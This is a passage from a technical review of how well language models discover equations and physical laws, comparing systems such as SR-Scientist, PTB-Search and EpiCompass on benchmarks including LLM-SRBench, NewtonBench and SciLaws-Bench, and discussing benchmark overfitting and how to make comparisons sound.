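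The cost per problem depends on the model as much as on the number of calls. SR-Scientist cost about $0.25 per problem with GPT-OSS-120B and $0.55 with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, although both tests allowed about 1,000 calls. In Peng and colleagues' comparison, LLM-SR cost over $9 per problem because DeepSeek wrote about 15,000 tokens of reasoning for each request. LLM-SR would have cost much less with a model that reasons less.

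The same system with the same model gets different scores in different papers. With GPT-OSS-20B on LSR-Synth, Xia and colleagues report 42.6% for SR-Scientist and 33.3% for LLM-SR, while Li and colleagues report 48.1% and 28.9%. SR-Scientist's lead is 9 points in one paper and 19 in the other, so a 10-point gap between systems from separate papers could easily come from the test settings. Comparing answers problem by problem would help, but *AutoSR* (2026) points out that Shojaee and colleagues published only totals for LSR-Transform. AutoSR, another agent system, found all six LSR-Transform equations in its test, but no one can check which earlier systems also found them.

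## How much of the benchmark success comes from the language model?

SR-Scientist, a system that combines an LLM, its analysis code, an optimiser and a store of past equations, scored 63.6% on LSR-Synth. We can't tell from the score alone whether the LLM supplied scientific knowledge that nothing else in the system could replace, or only common terms, such as x² and sin t, that any list of standard functions would contain.

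Controlled tests can show how much the LLM contributes to benchmark success. One test keeps the data, fitting and search the same and changes only the source of the candidate terms. If a list written without any knowledge of the subject does as well as the LLM, the problems didn't require the LLM's knowledge. Another test compares revising earlier equations with making independent proposals, using the same number of LLM calls, which shows whether revision helps. Two papers from July 2026 ran these tests on LLM-SRBench.

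### A fixed list of terms

Yao and colleagues ran the same search on three pools of candidate terms:

- **Fixed list.** For each variable v, this pool contains v, v², v³, sin(av), cos(av), exp(av), exp(−av), log(|v| + a), √|v| and |v|^a, where a is an adjustable constant. With products of two variables, it has 10 terms for problems with one input, 30 for two inputs and 60 for three. The terms are the same whatever the variables mean.
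- **LLM terms.** An LLM proposes 14 terms for the problem, and the software adds up to 20 products of them.
- **Combined.** This pool contains both sets, without duplicates.

The search is *greedy*, meaning it adds one term at a time and never removes one. It starts with a weighted sum of the inputs. In each round, it tries adding each remaining term, refits all the constants from ten starting points, and keeps the term that reduces the training error most. It stops after five rounds, or earlier if the best new term lowers the NMSE by less than 0.1% or the error is already practically zero. With 60 terms, this takes up to 275 trial additions.

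The LSR-Synth reaction equation from earlier shows why such a simple method can work:

dA/dt = −kA² − kA·exp(−kₛt) + kₚ·sin(ωA)

No textbook contains this equation, but A², A·exp(−at) and sin(aA) are all on the fixed list, so the search only has to pick three terms out of 30. Yao and colleagues call such an equation *reachable*, meaning that a search that knows nothing about the subject can find it with a given list and amount of computing. An LLM can't recite a whole equation on LSR-Synth, but most of the equations there combine familiar functions.

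The table gives averages over four runs on 129 LSR-Synth problems. "Strict" means an NMSE below 0.00000001 both inside and outside the fitted range.

| Pool of terms | Within 1% | Strict | Right form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | 77.7% | 39.5% | 19.8% |
| LLM terms, with variable names | 49.8% | 13.8% | 8.1% |
| LLM terms, without names | 41.1% | 6.6% | 2.7% |
| Fixed list and LLM terms, with names | 77.3% | 39.3% | 18.8% |
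| Fixed list and LLM terms, without names | 77.7% | 40.9% | 20.2% |
| Powers and a few products only | 27.5% | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| Powers, products and LLM terms, with names | 58.1% | 16.7% | 10.1% |

Adding the LLM's terms to the full fixed list made practically no difference. When the team cut the list down to powers and a few products, adding the LLM's terms more than doubled the share of problems solved to within 1%. So the LLM can supply missing functions, but the full list lacked few that mattered. Variable names clearly helped the LLM choose better terms. They didn't help the combined search, because the full list already solved 254 of the 257 cases that the LLM's terms with names solved to within 1% over the four runs.

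On problems with three inputs, the LLM-only pool had at most 34 terms, compared with 60 in the fixed list. This may partly explain why it solved only about 7 of the 44 physics problems, while the fixed list solved 28. But pool size can't explain why the combined pool gained nothing. Single runs with GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and two other models gave similar results, with net changes of −4 to +2 problems.

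The results for the equation's form are more favourable to the LLM. With names, the LLM's terms led to the right form in 42 of the 516 runs, including 26 that the fixed list had missed. The combined search found none of these 26, because it chose terms by training error and so followed a different path. Finding all 26 would have raised its accuracy on form from 19% to about 25%. Some of the 26 may reflect inconsistent judging, since a single dissenting vote out of ten counts as a failure, but a search that chose terms differently might still have made better use of the LLM's suggestions.

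Yao and colleagues took the basic functions from LaSR's settings but made their own choices about how to combine them. Because the benchmark's answers are public, knowing them could have influenced those choices. But the result doesn't depend on one particular list, since the search still reached 70.0% with a second list that had no cosines or adjustable powers. A larger genetic-programming search without an LLM solved between 16 and 21 of 30 problems that an earlier version of the search had missed.

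SRHarness later scored 95.5% on LSR-Synth, well above the 77.7% from a greedy search through a short, fixed list. If the scoring rules are similar, newer agents contribute something that the greedy search can't. This could be scientific knowledge or better searching.

### Revising old equations or drawing new ones

LLM-SR and its successors show the LLM its best equations so far and ask for better ones. *Dictionaries, Not Darwin* (Li, 2026) tested whether this works better than asking for a fresh equation every time. The test used 25 problems with three runs each, and every method had 100 calls to the same DeepSeek model. A run counted as solved if the NMSE outside the fitted range was below 0.000001.

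| Method | Median out-of-range NMSE | Runs solved, of 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh proposals | 0.049 | 16 |
| Revising earlier equations | 0.045 | 16 |
| Combining several good equations | 0.200 | 11 |
| PTB-Search | 0.000000005 | 50 |

Revision did no better than fresh sampling, and asking the LLM to combine good equations made the results worse. The quality of the first proposals strongly predicted which runs would succeed, partly because a run that starts with a good equation can keep it.

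This seems to contradict LLM-SR's original tests, in which removing repeated refinement made the error far larger, but that comparison used only one problem and GPT-3.5. A budget of 100 calls may also be too small for revision to help, and results with larger budgets are mixed. When Pang and colleagues allowed 1,000 candidates per problem, LLM-SR with Llama 3.1 8B solved 60% of the materials problems to within 1%, while independent sampling solved 24%. With Qwen3 4B, LLM-SR solved 44% and independent sampling solved 52%.

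How well revision works may also depend on what the LLM is told about the earlier equation. Pang's own system, Deliberate Evolution, gives the LLM information about patterns in the residuals. Removing its diagnostic tools cut the number of physics problems solved from seven to two. These are small numbers from one small model, but they suggest that Li's result applies mainly to revision guided by a score alone.

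### How PTB-Search works

Li noticed that the right terms were often spread over several proposals, none of which was right as a whole. PTB-Search therefore collects terms and leaves the choice among them to a numerical search:

1. The LLM writes 100 independent equations from the same prompt.
2. The software splits them into their added terms and puts these in a dictionary, along with some generic functions.
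3. A search looks for the best weighted sum of up to six terms. Least squares sets the weights, and part of the training data, held back from the fitting, provides the score.

The last step uses a *beam search*, which keeps several promising sets, extends each with every possible term, keeps the best of the results and repeats. Unlike a greedy search, it doesn't commit to one set early on.

The set search scores a set of terms as a whole, whereas the influence scores in IGSR rate each term separately. To compare the two approaches, Li gave several selection methods the same dictionaries, using proposals from Llama 3.1 8B, and ran each method three times on each of the 239 LLM-SRBench problems. Two methods that ranked single terms succeeded in 74 and 78 of the 717 runs. The original set search succeeded in 135, and three refined versions succeeded in between 165 and 169.

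Single-term scores fail partly because the dictionary can contain near-copies of the same term. Suppose the true law is sin t + x², and the dictionary contains sin t, sin(0.99t) and sin(1.01t). One possible score counts how often the search selects each term when it fits different parts of the data. If 90% of the fits include one of the three sines, each sine may appear in only 30%, so a mediocre term that appears in 40% ranks above them all. Another possible score is how much the error rises after removing a term and refitting the rest. Removing one sine barely raises the error, because the other two can replace it. A search over sets compares {sin t, x²} directly with {sin t, sin(1.01t)}, and the first fits better.

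Li tested only IGSR's scoring method, but the full system also uses the scores to prompt the LLM for new terms. The comparison therefore shows that IGSR might improve with a different selection step, but it does not show that PTB-Search is the better system.

### Where the useful terms came from

On all 239 problems, the original version of PTB-Search reached 73.2% numeric accuracy at a tolerance of 10%, using Llama 3.1 8B and 100 calls per problem. LLM-SR had reached 49.2% with the same model and 1,000 calls. That baseline is not very strong, because PySR, which uses no LLM, averages about 48% in Shojaee and colleagues' original tests when its results are weighted the same way.

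Li also ran the search with only the LLM's terms and with only the generic functions. Each cell gives the number of runs solved, then the median NMSE outside the fitted range.

| Problems and model | Runs | LLM terms only | Generic terms only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development problems, DeepSeek | 75 | 36 / 0.0000035 | 35 / 0.000027 | 50 / 0.000000005 |
| Blind problems, DeepSeek | 90 | 15 / 0.0049 | 24 / 0.0019 | 23 / 0.00095 |
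| All problems, DeepSeek-V4 | 239 | 36 / 0.019 | 53 / 0.052 | 63 / 0.0046 |
| All problems, Llama 3.1 8B | 717 | 76 / 0.079 | 160 / 0.052 | 135 / 0.027 |

Li designed the method using the development problems and left the blind problems unused until the design was final. On the development problems, adding terms from the LLM to the generic ones raised the number solved from 35 to 50. On the blind problems, adding them made no real difference to the number solved, although the median error halved.

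The last two rows show that the value of the LLM's terms depends on the model. In both, generic terms alone solved 22% of the runs. Adding Llama's terms lowered this to 19%, probably because more terms also mean more wrong combinations that fit the training data. Adding DeepSeek-V4's terms raised it to 26%. Li notes that the two models score almost the same at a tolerance of 10% (73.2% and 77.0%) and infers that model strength is not the main factor. The stricter count suggests that model strength matters more than Li infers. Li also traced 73% of the failures on the blind problems to terms missing from the dictionary, so a model that proposed better terms could still help a lot.

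### Accurate predictions from the wrong equation

Both methods build equations as weighted sums, and most LSR-Synth equations have that form, so results on LSR-Synth may overstate how well the methods work in general. LSR-Transform is a harder test for them because many of its equations are products and quotients, such as m = 4E/(x²(ω² + ω₀²)). A search over sums can find this equation only if the whole quotient is supplied as a single term. On LSR-Transform, PTB-Search's numeric accuracy was 48% with Llama and 55% with DeepSeek-V4, compared with 57% for PySR in the original tests. Yao and colleagues didn't test their fixed list on LSR-Transform. An LLM that knows the original equations should help most on these problems, but recall is also hardest to rule out on them.

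A more serious objection is that good numeric scores often come from the wrong equation. Li's main example of a solved problem is BPG10, which concerns the growth of a population P. PTB-Search returned a constant plus weighted versions of five terms:

t^1.131, exp(−0.192t), P, t²P and √P

The NMSE outside the fitted range was 0.0000000002. But the form that Yao and colleagues report recovering for BPG10 is P + P^(1/3), which has no t. The data come from one simulated population, so terms in t can make up for the wrong power of P, just as cos t could replace x for a spring released only once.

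This kind of error is common. The typical PTB-Search equation uses all six permitted terms, and only 1% to 2% of the equations had the right form, even after automatic simplification. With the same LLM, LLM-SR found the right form on about 20% of the problems. The two figures come from different judges, and Li argues that a long sum will nearly always fail this test even when it predicts well. Still, PTB-Search had much better numeric accuracy than LLM-SR and much worse symbolic accuracy, so the 73.2% can't be read as a rate of discovery.

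Yao and colleagues' fixed list has a milder version of this problem. It doesn't contain sin(log(A + 1)), which appears in eight of the 36 chemistry equations, yet the search solved about 33 of the 36 to within 1%. In several cases, it must have replaced that term with others. The substitution is easy because the Taylor series of sin(log(A + 1)) begins A − A²/2 + A³/6, and all three powers are on the list. At A = 0.5, the sum of these three terms is only 0.4% off.

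The team also removed the type of function that each equation needed, such as all exponentials, on 15 problems. Accuracy at 1% fell only from 63% to 53%, but the share that passed the strict test fell from 20% to 2%. So a fixed list's high score at 1% shows that the benchmark's numeric test is easy to pass without scientific knowledge. It is weaker evidence of whether knowledge would help to find the true equation, which the fixed list usually failed to do.

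### When language models beat PySR

In December 2025, *Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* reported a large advantage for LLMs. It used LLM-SR's method with four models on simulated physical systems from LLM-SRBench. Judging by the percentages, there were probably 29 systems.

| Method | Within 10%, in range | Within 10%, out of range | Mean out-of-range NMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
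| PySR | 14% | 3% | 476 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 55% | 48% | 275 |
| GPT-5 | 55% | 52% | 266 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59% | 52% | 1,009 |
| GPT-5-chat | 48% | 34% | 91,118 |

The gap in out-of-range accuracy is too large to dismiss. The mean errors are much less favourable to the LLMs, and DeepSeek-R1's and GPT-5-chat's are worse than PySR's, though a few bad equations can dominate a mean. The paper attributes the LLMs' advantage to their ability to propose and revise whole equation structures from knowledge, while PySR makes small local changes.

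One of its published examples suggests a simpler explanation. For an oscillator with position x and velocity v, GPT-5 returned a weighted sum of x, tx, x³, v, x²v, v³, a shifted sine of t and a constant. All of these except the constant are on Yao and colleagues' fixed list, if we write the shifted sine as a sine plus a cosine. Here GPT-5 supplied standard terms, and the optimiser could choose among them by setting the weights. The fixed list does much the same, and it solved about 28 of the 44 LSR-Synth physics problems to within 1%. PySR is slow at this because it has to assemble such a sum piece by piece.

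PySR also ran on its default settings, and its results depend heavily on how long it runs. In Li's tests, it succeeded in 1 of 75 runs with one budget and 16 with a larger one. The December comparison therefore supports using an LLM instead of a default PySR run on problems like these. Showing that scientific knowledge was responsible would have required a fixed-list control and a version without variable names.

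### How a field overfits its benchmark

Researchers can overfit to a benchmark, much as a model overfits to the noise in its training data, even if every paper follows the rules. Many of the systems described so far report results on the same 239 problems, and the true equations are public. Developers can therefore see which terms their system keeps missing, and adjust its prompts or its list of functions until it finds them. There is also a separate risk that a newer LLM has memorised the equations.

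Choosing the best of several versions also inflates scores by chance. Suppose ten versions of a system would each solve half of all possible problems of this kind. On 129 problems, each score has a standard error of about 4.4 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the best of the ten would score about 57% on average, seven points above the true rate. In practice, the versions tend to succeed on the same problems, so the effect is smaller, but it never lowers the reported score. Li's blind problems guard against this. The LLM's terms seemed to add 15 solved runs on the development problems, but that gain didn't carry over to the blind ones.

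Comparisons with other systems are often uneven too. *DIGEST* (2026) limited LLM-SR to 100 generated programs, while the original tests used about 10,000. The limit was meant to keep costs comparable, which is a fair aim, but the results then show only how LLM-SR performs very early in its search. *DIGEST* also removed the scientific descriptions from the prompts, although they are one of LLM-SR's main advantages. *SymbolicLM* allowed LLM-SR 32 equations. At LLM-SR's usual four per prompt, that is eight prompts, so at least two of its ten islands would never receive one.

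A baseline score copied from an earlier paper may come from a weaker model than the one used with the new method. It is reasonable to compare Li's 73.2% with the copied 49.2%, because both come from Llama 3.1 8B, but not to compare the 77.0% from DeepSeek-V4 with the same baseline. Changing the model alone can have a large effect. In Shojaee and colleagues' tests, replacing GPT-3.5 with GPT-4o-mini nearly tripled LLM-SR's symbolic accuracy on LSR-Transform.

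### What a sound comparison needs

To measure what an LLM contributes, researchers should change only that part of the system. Peng and colleagues tested the contribution of data analysis this way, by switching off only their agents' scripts. Yao and colleagues changed only the source of the terms. A full test would run the same search with terms from the LLM, generic terms and both, and repeat the LLM runs without variable names. Using several selection methods would show whether the search fails to use good suggestions.

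Budgets are harder to equalise, because every way of measuring them favours some systems. Counting LLM calls leaves out the processor time that PTB-Search and PySR spend on searching. Counting tokens favours systems that generate little text, such as LLM-PySR, which used about 4% as many tokens as LLM-SR on the Feynman equations in *Language models guide symbolic equation discovery by controlling search*. When Saveliev and colleagues gave every system about 265,000 tokens on their lung tumour data, LLM-SR made only 116 calls. Reporting accuracy at several budgets would show which system is better on a small budget and which on a large one. Peng and colleagues did something similar on two scheduling and packing tasks, comparing systems at equal numbers of evaluations and at equal cost.

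The choice of problems matters as much as the procedure. Yao and colleagues suggest running fixed lists on new problems before releasing them, labelling those that the lists can solve, and building a separate group around functions the lists don't contain. Keeping the answers private would also help. The functions missing from the lists should be ones that scientific knowledge can help find, rather than arbitrary ones. The saturation term S/(K + S) would be suitable because it isn't on Yao and colleagues' fixed list, but a biologist who reads that S is a food concentration would think of it at once. Data from several runs with different starting conditions would make it harder for a sum of other terms to replace it.

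## Can current models find laws from real measurements and in altered worlds?

Fitting a fixed list of terms can solve most LSR-Synth problems to within 1%, and a model that has memorized the textbook law can often rearrange it to solve an LSR-Transform problem. Two newer kinds of test are harder to pass in these ways. One changes a known law of physics and lets the model run simulated experiments to find the new version. The other uses real measurements for which nobody knows the right equation, so the model's formula is compared with the best published ones.

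### Altered laws in NewtonBench

Zheng, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *NewtonBench*, altered 12 laws of physics. One series of changes to Newton's law of gravitation, F = G·m₁m₂/r², runs as follows:

| Level | Altered law |
|---|---|
| Easy | F = G′·m₁m₂/r^1.5 |
| Medium | F = G′·(m₁m₂)²/r^1.5 |
| Hard | F = G′·(m₁ + m₂)²/r^1.5 |

Each law has three such series, which makes 108 altered laws in all. None of the changes adds a variable, and the new constant G′ takes whatever units the formula needs.

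A model that recites the textbook law gets every altered law wrong. GPT-4.1 and two other models guessed none of the altered laws correctly without measurements, even with a hint that the law was not the usual one. By contrast, GPT-4.1 could write 35% of the LSR-Transform equations without data. However, the paper's appendix lists all the altered laws, so a model trained since October 2025 may have seen them.

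Knowledge of physics still helps with the easy laws, because the same quantities matter in roughly the same way, but it can mislead with the hard ones. Under the hard law in the table, a force still acts on a body with no mass, and another series begins with F = G′·m₁/r², where the second mass has no effect. Zheng and colleagues accept that some of their laws are physically implausible. A low score on the hard laws therefore partly reflects how strange those laws are, as with the invented terms in LSR-Synth.

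### Experiments on a hidden law

The model starts with no data and can run up to ten rounds of experiments, with up to 20 sets of inputs in each, before submitting a formula. In the simplest setting, it chooses the masses and the distance and receives the force. In the other two settings, the law is one part of a larger system, and the model sees only the system's output. There are 324 tasks in total.

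For the speed of sound, for example, the simulator sends a pulse through a gas to a wall at distance d and returns the time t until the echo arrives. Since t = 2d/v, the model can calculate the speed v from d and t. The textbook law is v = √(γRT/M), where T is the temperature, M the molar mass of the gas and γ a property of the gas. One altered version replaces T with T². Doubling the temperature then halves the echo time instead of shortening it by 29%, so two well-chosen measurements are enough to reject the textbook law.

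GPT-4.1 solved the easy gravity law by a similar comparison. It divided the measured forces by the predictions of 1/r² and got ratios such as 1.414, 3.162 and 31.62, which are the square roots of 2, 10 and 1,000. The measured force was therefore larger than predicted by a factor of √r. GPT-4.1 then wrote a program that tried 71 exponents, and the best was 1.5.

The table shows symbolic accuracy when the models could run Python code.

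| Model | Easy law, measured directly | Hard law, measured directly | Easy law, complex system | Hard law, complex system | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90% | 83% | 74% | 38% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90% | 67% | 60% | 22% | 64% |
| GPT-5-mini | 88% | 52% | 44% | 4% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74% | 35% | 38% | 3% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52% | 20% | 13% | 2% | 19% |

The hard law and the complex system each lower the scores, and most of these models fail when the two are combined. The team proved that a finite number of noise-free measurements, together with the information the model is given about the system, is enough to identify each law, even in the complex systems. The proof doesn't guarantee that 200 measurements are enough.

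### Noise and the code tool

Adding random noise of just 0.0001 to the measurements lowered GPT-5-mini's accuracy by 12% to 16%. If that noise is a fraction of the measured value, comparing the force at two distances, one twice the other, would still give the exponent of a simple power law as 1.5 with an error of about 0.0002. The drop therefore probably comes more from how the model handles ratios that are no longer exact than from a lack of information in the data.

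Less expectedly, the code tool helped the weaker models but not GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4.1's overall accuracy rose from below 10% to 19%, while GPT-5's fell from 75.9% to 73.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 65.4% to 63.7%. These drops are only slightly larger than the typical variation between runs, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini also did worse when allowed even one code run.

Gemini 2.5 Flash made two attempts to find an altered law of heat and succeeded only without code. The textbook law is Q = m·c·ΔT, where Q is the heat, m the mass, c the specific heat and ΔT the change in temperature. Without code, the model noticed that doubling c multiplied the heat by about 5.7. Since log₂ 5.7 is about 2.51, it tried c^2.5, which was correct. With code, it tested c² and (ΔT)², found that neither fit, and submitted the textbook law, even though its own results had already ruled that law out.

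Zheng and colleagues suggest that strong models with a code tool settle too early on refining a familiar formula, but they describe their evidence as correlational. Newer models may also use code better, since running scripts clearly helped the DeepSeek agents in AgenticEvolve.

### Does it matter which experiments the model chooses?

In *Explore, Then Commit*, Mandve and Fernando (2026) had a program choose the measurements instead of the LLM. The program first varies one input at a time, and the LLM proposes up to five laws from the results. The program then searches 2,048 possible measurements and takes those for which the proposed laws' predictions differ most. Finally, the LLM receives all the results in a fresh prompt and produces the final law. They tested this only in the setting without a larger system, and without noise.

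On medium laws with a code tool, GPT-4.1-mini used 22.5 measurements per task when it chose freely and 8.6 under this procedure, and its symbolic accuracy rose from 17% to 40%. With GPT-4.1, the number of measurements fell from 43.0 to 8.9, but accuracy rose only from 38% to 43%. Part of this reduction in measurements is automatic, because the program limits each later batch to four measurements and the free-choice version has no enforced limit.

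Choosing measurements at random worked about as well as choosing them by disagreement. With GPT-4.1 and the code tool, random choice led to 11 correct laws in 24 attempts, and each of the two disagreement rules led to 10.

A likely reason is that the program also gives the LLM an automatic power-law fit, which becomes linear after taking logarithms, as with Kepler's law. A law of the form F = C·m₁^a·m₂^b·r^−n has four unknowns, so four suitable measurements determine all of them, and it hardly matters which four. This fit doesn't work for laws built from sines or sums, and no version of the procedure found the altered laws for polarised light or damped oscillation. Choosing experiments carefully may matter more for such laws, but GPT-4.1 is too weak a model for these tests to show it.

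### Do models give up a familiar law?

*Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (Chauhan, 2026) directly tests what a model does when its data contradict a familiar law. Each problem comes in a familiar version and a slightly altered one. Gravity follows r^−2 in the familiar version and r^−2.3 in the altered one, while the drag force grows as v in one version and v^1.6 in the other. The prompt uses neutral variable names. The agent, a version of Claude Code, receives a fixed table of observations that it can analyse with Python.

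Chauhan scores the answer in two ways. The predictions must match both a later stretch of the same motion and a new motion with a different start, with a normalised error of at most 0.10. Separately, a program checks whether the formula has the right mechanism, such as the right exponent. The agent's readable answers to the altered problems fell into all four possible groups:

| | Right mechanism | Wrong mechanism |
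|---|---|---|
| Predictions pass | 2 (verified recovery) | 6 (predictive alternative) |
| Predictions fail | 3 (unstable recovery) | 7 (failed discovery) |

Two more answers were unreadable, so the agent found the altered law in 5 of 20 attempts. Four of these successes were for gravity. In one of them, the agent noticed that the orbit's closest point moved around the centre, which doesn't happen with r^−2. With r^−2.3, the closest point of a nearly circular orbit advances by about 70° each time round. Only one of the five gravity runs passed the prediction test, probably because the effect of a small error in a constant grows over several orbits.

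Drag gave the opposite result. All five runs passed the prediction test, but only one found the right exponent. In one run, the agent's own fit gave an exponent of about 1.54, close to the true 1.6, but it submitted ordinary linear drag because that was simpler. The two laws are hard to tell apart over a narrow range of speeds. While a body slows by 30%, the ratio between v^1.6 and v changes by only 19%, and adjusting the fitted constant can offset much of that. Scoring only forecasts, as *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) does, would count all five drag runs as successes unless the test conditions distinguished the two laws better than these did.

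This study is small and unfinished. Chauhan had attempted 23 of 60 planned runs, and only two were on familiar versions (both succeeded). Chauhan also hadn't finished checking whether the observations contained enough information to identify the altered laws. The results therefore can't show that familiarity caused the failures, since a program that has no built-in knowledge of physics, such as PySR, might have failed on the same data.

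*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides more evidence of the same fault. In 16% of 243 NewtonBench runs, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite kept a hypothesis although it had recognised evidence against it. It more often made claims that its own data didn't support (25% of runs).

The proposed remedy, EpiCompass, keeps a tree of all hypotheses so far and checks each against every experiment. The LLM assigns each hypothesis a degree of belief, chooses each new hypothesis from four candidates, and must review the whole tree before giving its final answer. The table gives symbolic accuracy on NewtonBench.

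| Model | Plain agent, all tasks | EpiCompass, all tasks | Plain agent, hardest tasks | EpiCompass, hardest tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 46.6% | 60.9% | 3.7% | 11.1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 37.7% | 53.0% | 7.4% | 17.6% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 66.5% | 72.1% | 12.5% | 16.7% |

Flash-Lite held on to a contradicted hypothesis in 9.5% of runs, down from 16%. Drawing four candidates without the tree raised Flash-Lite's accuracy only to 49.9%, so most of the gain seems to come from checking candidates against the full record. The three models still fail on most of the hardest tasks, which combine a hard law with a complex system. But all three are fairly light, and GPT-5 had already reached 40% on those tasks in 2025, so little can be inferred from the table about the strongest current models.

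### Real measurements and published formulas

Altered laws are easy to score because their answers are known, but they are artificial. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines tests on altered laws with tests on real measurements in a benchmark called SciLaws-Bench. It has 118 problems from six disciplines, based on 381 papers and about 8 million data points. Each problem comes with at least one published formula and a public dataset.

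In the first setting, SciLaws-Real, the model receives part of the data and must predict the rest, which may cover later dates, larger inputs or new conditions. In 52 of the problems, the formula has to work for entire groups missing from the model's data. In one of these, the model must find how a crystal's refractive index depends on wavelength. It gets data on 11 crystals, and the test then keeps the form of its formula but refits a few constants for each of three other crystals.

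The fit score compares the formula with the best published one. For most error measures it is

S = 1 − ½·(error of the new formula / error of the best published formula)

with negative values set to 0. Suppose the published formula has an error of 0.02. A new formula with the same error scores 0.5, one with an error of 0.01 scores 0.75, and any formula with an error of 0.04 or more scores 0.

A separate validity score measures whether the formula makes scientific sense. Each problem has a list of requirements drawn from the literature, such as that a quantity can't be negative or must rise with temperature. GPT-5.4-mini checks these by running the formula and reading its code. The score is the share of requirements that the formula meets.

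Because the answers are Python programs, a model could write one that stores the data in a table and looks up each prediction. Such a program might fit very well without containing any law. A formula that fails a check for lookup tables and excess constants therefore gets a validity score of 0, regardless of its other merits.

In the second setting, SciLaws-Parallel, the model must find a hidden law by experiment. LLM agents create this law by changing a published formula, for instance by adding a term for how rock absorbs an earthquake's energy over distance. The team fits the law's constants to the real data and takes the noise from the same data, but scales the noise down where it would hide the law. The model can request data up to ten times. It gets a structure score of 0.5 if it finds the published form, 0.75 if it also finds most of the added terms, and 1 if it finds the whole law.

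### Results for fourteen models

Every model ran as an agent with access to Python, at a medium reasoning setting, for up to 30 turns. The scores below are averages over all problems, multiplied by 100. The last column shows how many of the published formulas the model could write from memory.

| Model | Fit, real data | Validity, real data | Structure, hidden laws | Formulas recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
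| GPT-6 | 51.3 | 82.9 | 72.5 | 33.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.1 | 81.8 | 58.3 | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 48.9 | 80.8 | 58.7 | 44.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 47.4 | 78.7 | 47.7 | 28.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 46.1 | 74.6 | 50.4 | 28.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 45.8 | 74.2 | 52.1 | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.9 | 80.2 | 50.0 | 33.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 44.0 | 81.3 | 49.8 | 31.4% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 43.8 | 72.7 | 50.4 | 35.6% |
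| GPT-5-mini | 40.7 | 77.0 | 44.7 | 31.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 40.6 | 74.1 | 46.6 | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.1 | 80.9 | 48.1 | 34.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 37.2 | 72.5 | 42.6 | 29.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.6 | 56.0 | 33.5 | 15.3% |

GPT-6's fit score of 51.3 means that its formulas were, on average, about as good as the best published ones. Large gains on some problems offset failures on others, so the score doesn't mean that GPT-6 beat scientists on 51% of the problems. Still, matching the published formulas on average within 30 turns is a strong result for problems that the team chose because the published laws left room for improvement.

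GPT-6 leads GPT-5.5 by 1.2 points in fit (95% confidence interval −1.5 to 4.0), which could be due to the choice of problems. Its lead in structure is much clearer, at 14.2 points (interval 8.9 to 19.7). GPT-6 recovered 42% of the hidden laws in full.

The structure scores again depend on GPT-5.4-mini as the judge. On 135 answers, its score matched that of a panel of five experts 67% of the time and was within one level 98.5% of the time. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the exact share of complete recoveries.

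### A good fit and a sensible law

A formula that fits the data better is often not more valid. Huang and colleagues compared 9,279 pairs of formulas, each pair for the same problem, and found that the better-fitting formula was also more valid in 53.6% of them, counting ties in validity as half. This is barely above the 50% expected by chance. Counting ties this way pulls the figure towards 50%, and it means the better-fitting formula was not necessarily less valid in the other 46.4%. When the gap in fit was large (at least 0.4), the figure rose to 66.4%.

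Qwen3.7-Max produced the best fit to data on how gold captures neutrons, with a score of 0.73. But its formula contained a second resonance peak that isn't in the data. The formula met only two of five requirements, failed the check for hidden constants and got a validity score of 0.

The proton's electric form factor shows the reverse. This quantity describes how the proton's charge is spread out, and the problem gives its ratio to a simple standard formula. The input, Q², measures how hard an electron strikes the proton. The training data run from Q² = 0.007 to 1.83, and the test data from 2.07 to 5.85. GPT-5.4-mini fitted several forms, all with an error of about 0.012 on the training data. Writing x for Q², five of them gave these predictions:

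| Form | Prediction at x = 1.83 | Prediction at x = 5.85 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/(1 + ax + bx² + cx³) | 0.84 | 0.09 |
| (1 + ax)/(1 + bx + cx² + dx³) | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 1 − ax/(1 + bx + cx²) | 0.84 | 1.02 |
| exp(−ax − bx²) | 0.86 | 0.53 |
| (r + (1 − r)·exp(−ax))/(1 + bx + cx²) | 0.85 | 0.34 |

The forms nearly agree at the edge of the training data but differ greatly at the far end of the test range. With its fitted constants, the third form divides by zero near x = 2.35. GPT-5.4-mini submitted the last form, which starts at exactly 1 and falls smoothly. This form met every validity requirement and scored 0.436 for fit, so its error was about 13% larger than that of the best published formula, which has eight constants.

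That was the third-best fit among the fourteen models. Eight models scored 0, and seven of those had a perfect validity score. A formula can meet the validity requirements and still be far off outside the range of its data, so the requirements can rule out bad laws but can't identify the right one.

### Recalled formulas and added terms

To measure recall, the team gave each model only a description of the variables and asked it five times for the standard formula. A formula counted as recalled if at least three answers matched the published one. All fourteen models recalled the same 11 formulas, and no model recalled any of another 46. Ten OpenAI models recalled an average of 28% of the formulas in this set, compared with 59% of the Feynman equations.

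On real data, models seldom beat the published formulas that they all knew. Averaged over the models, 12% of answers clearly beat the published formula on the 11 problems where every model recalled it, compared with 36% on the 46 problems where none did. For GPT-6, the shares were 36% and 59%. These results are hard to explain by recall, since repeating a published formula can only earn a tie. But the less familiar formulas may be weaker, and so easier to improve on.

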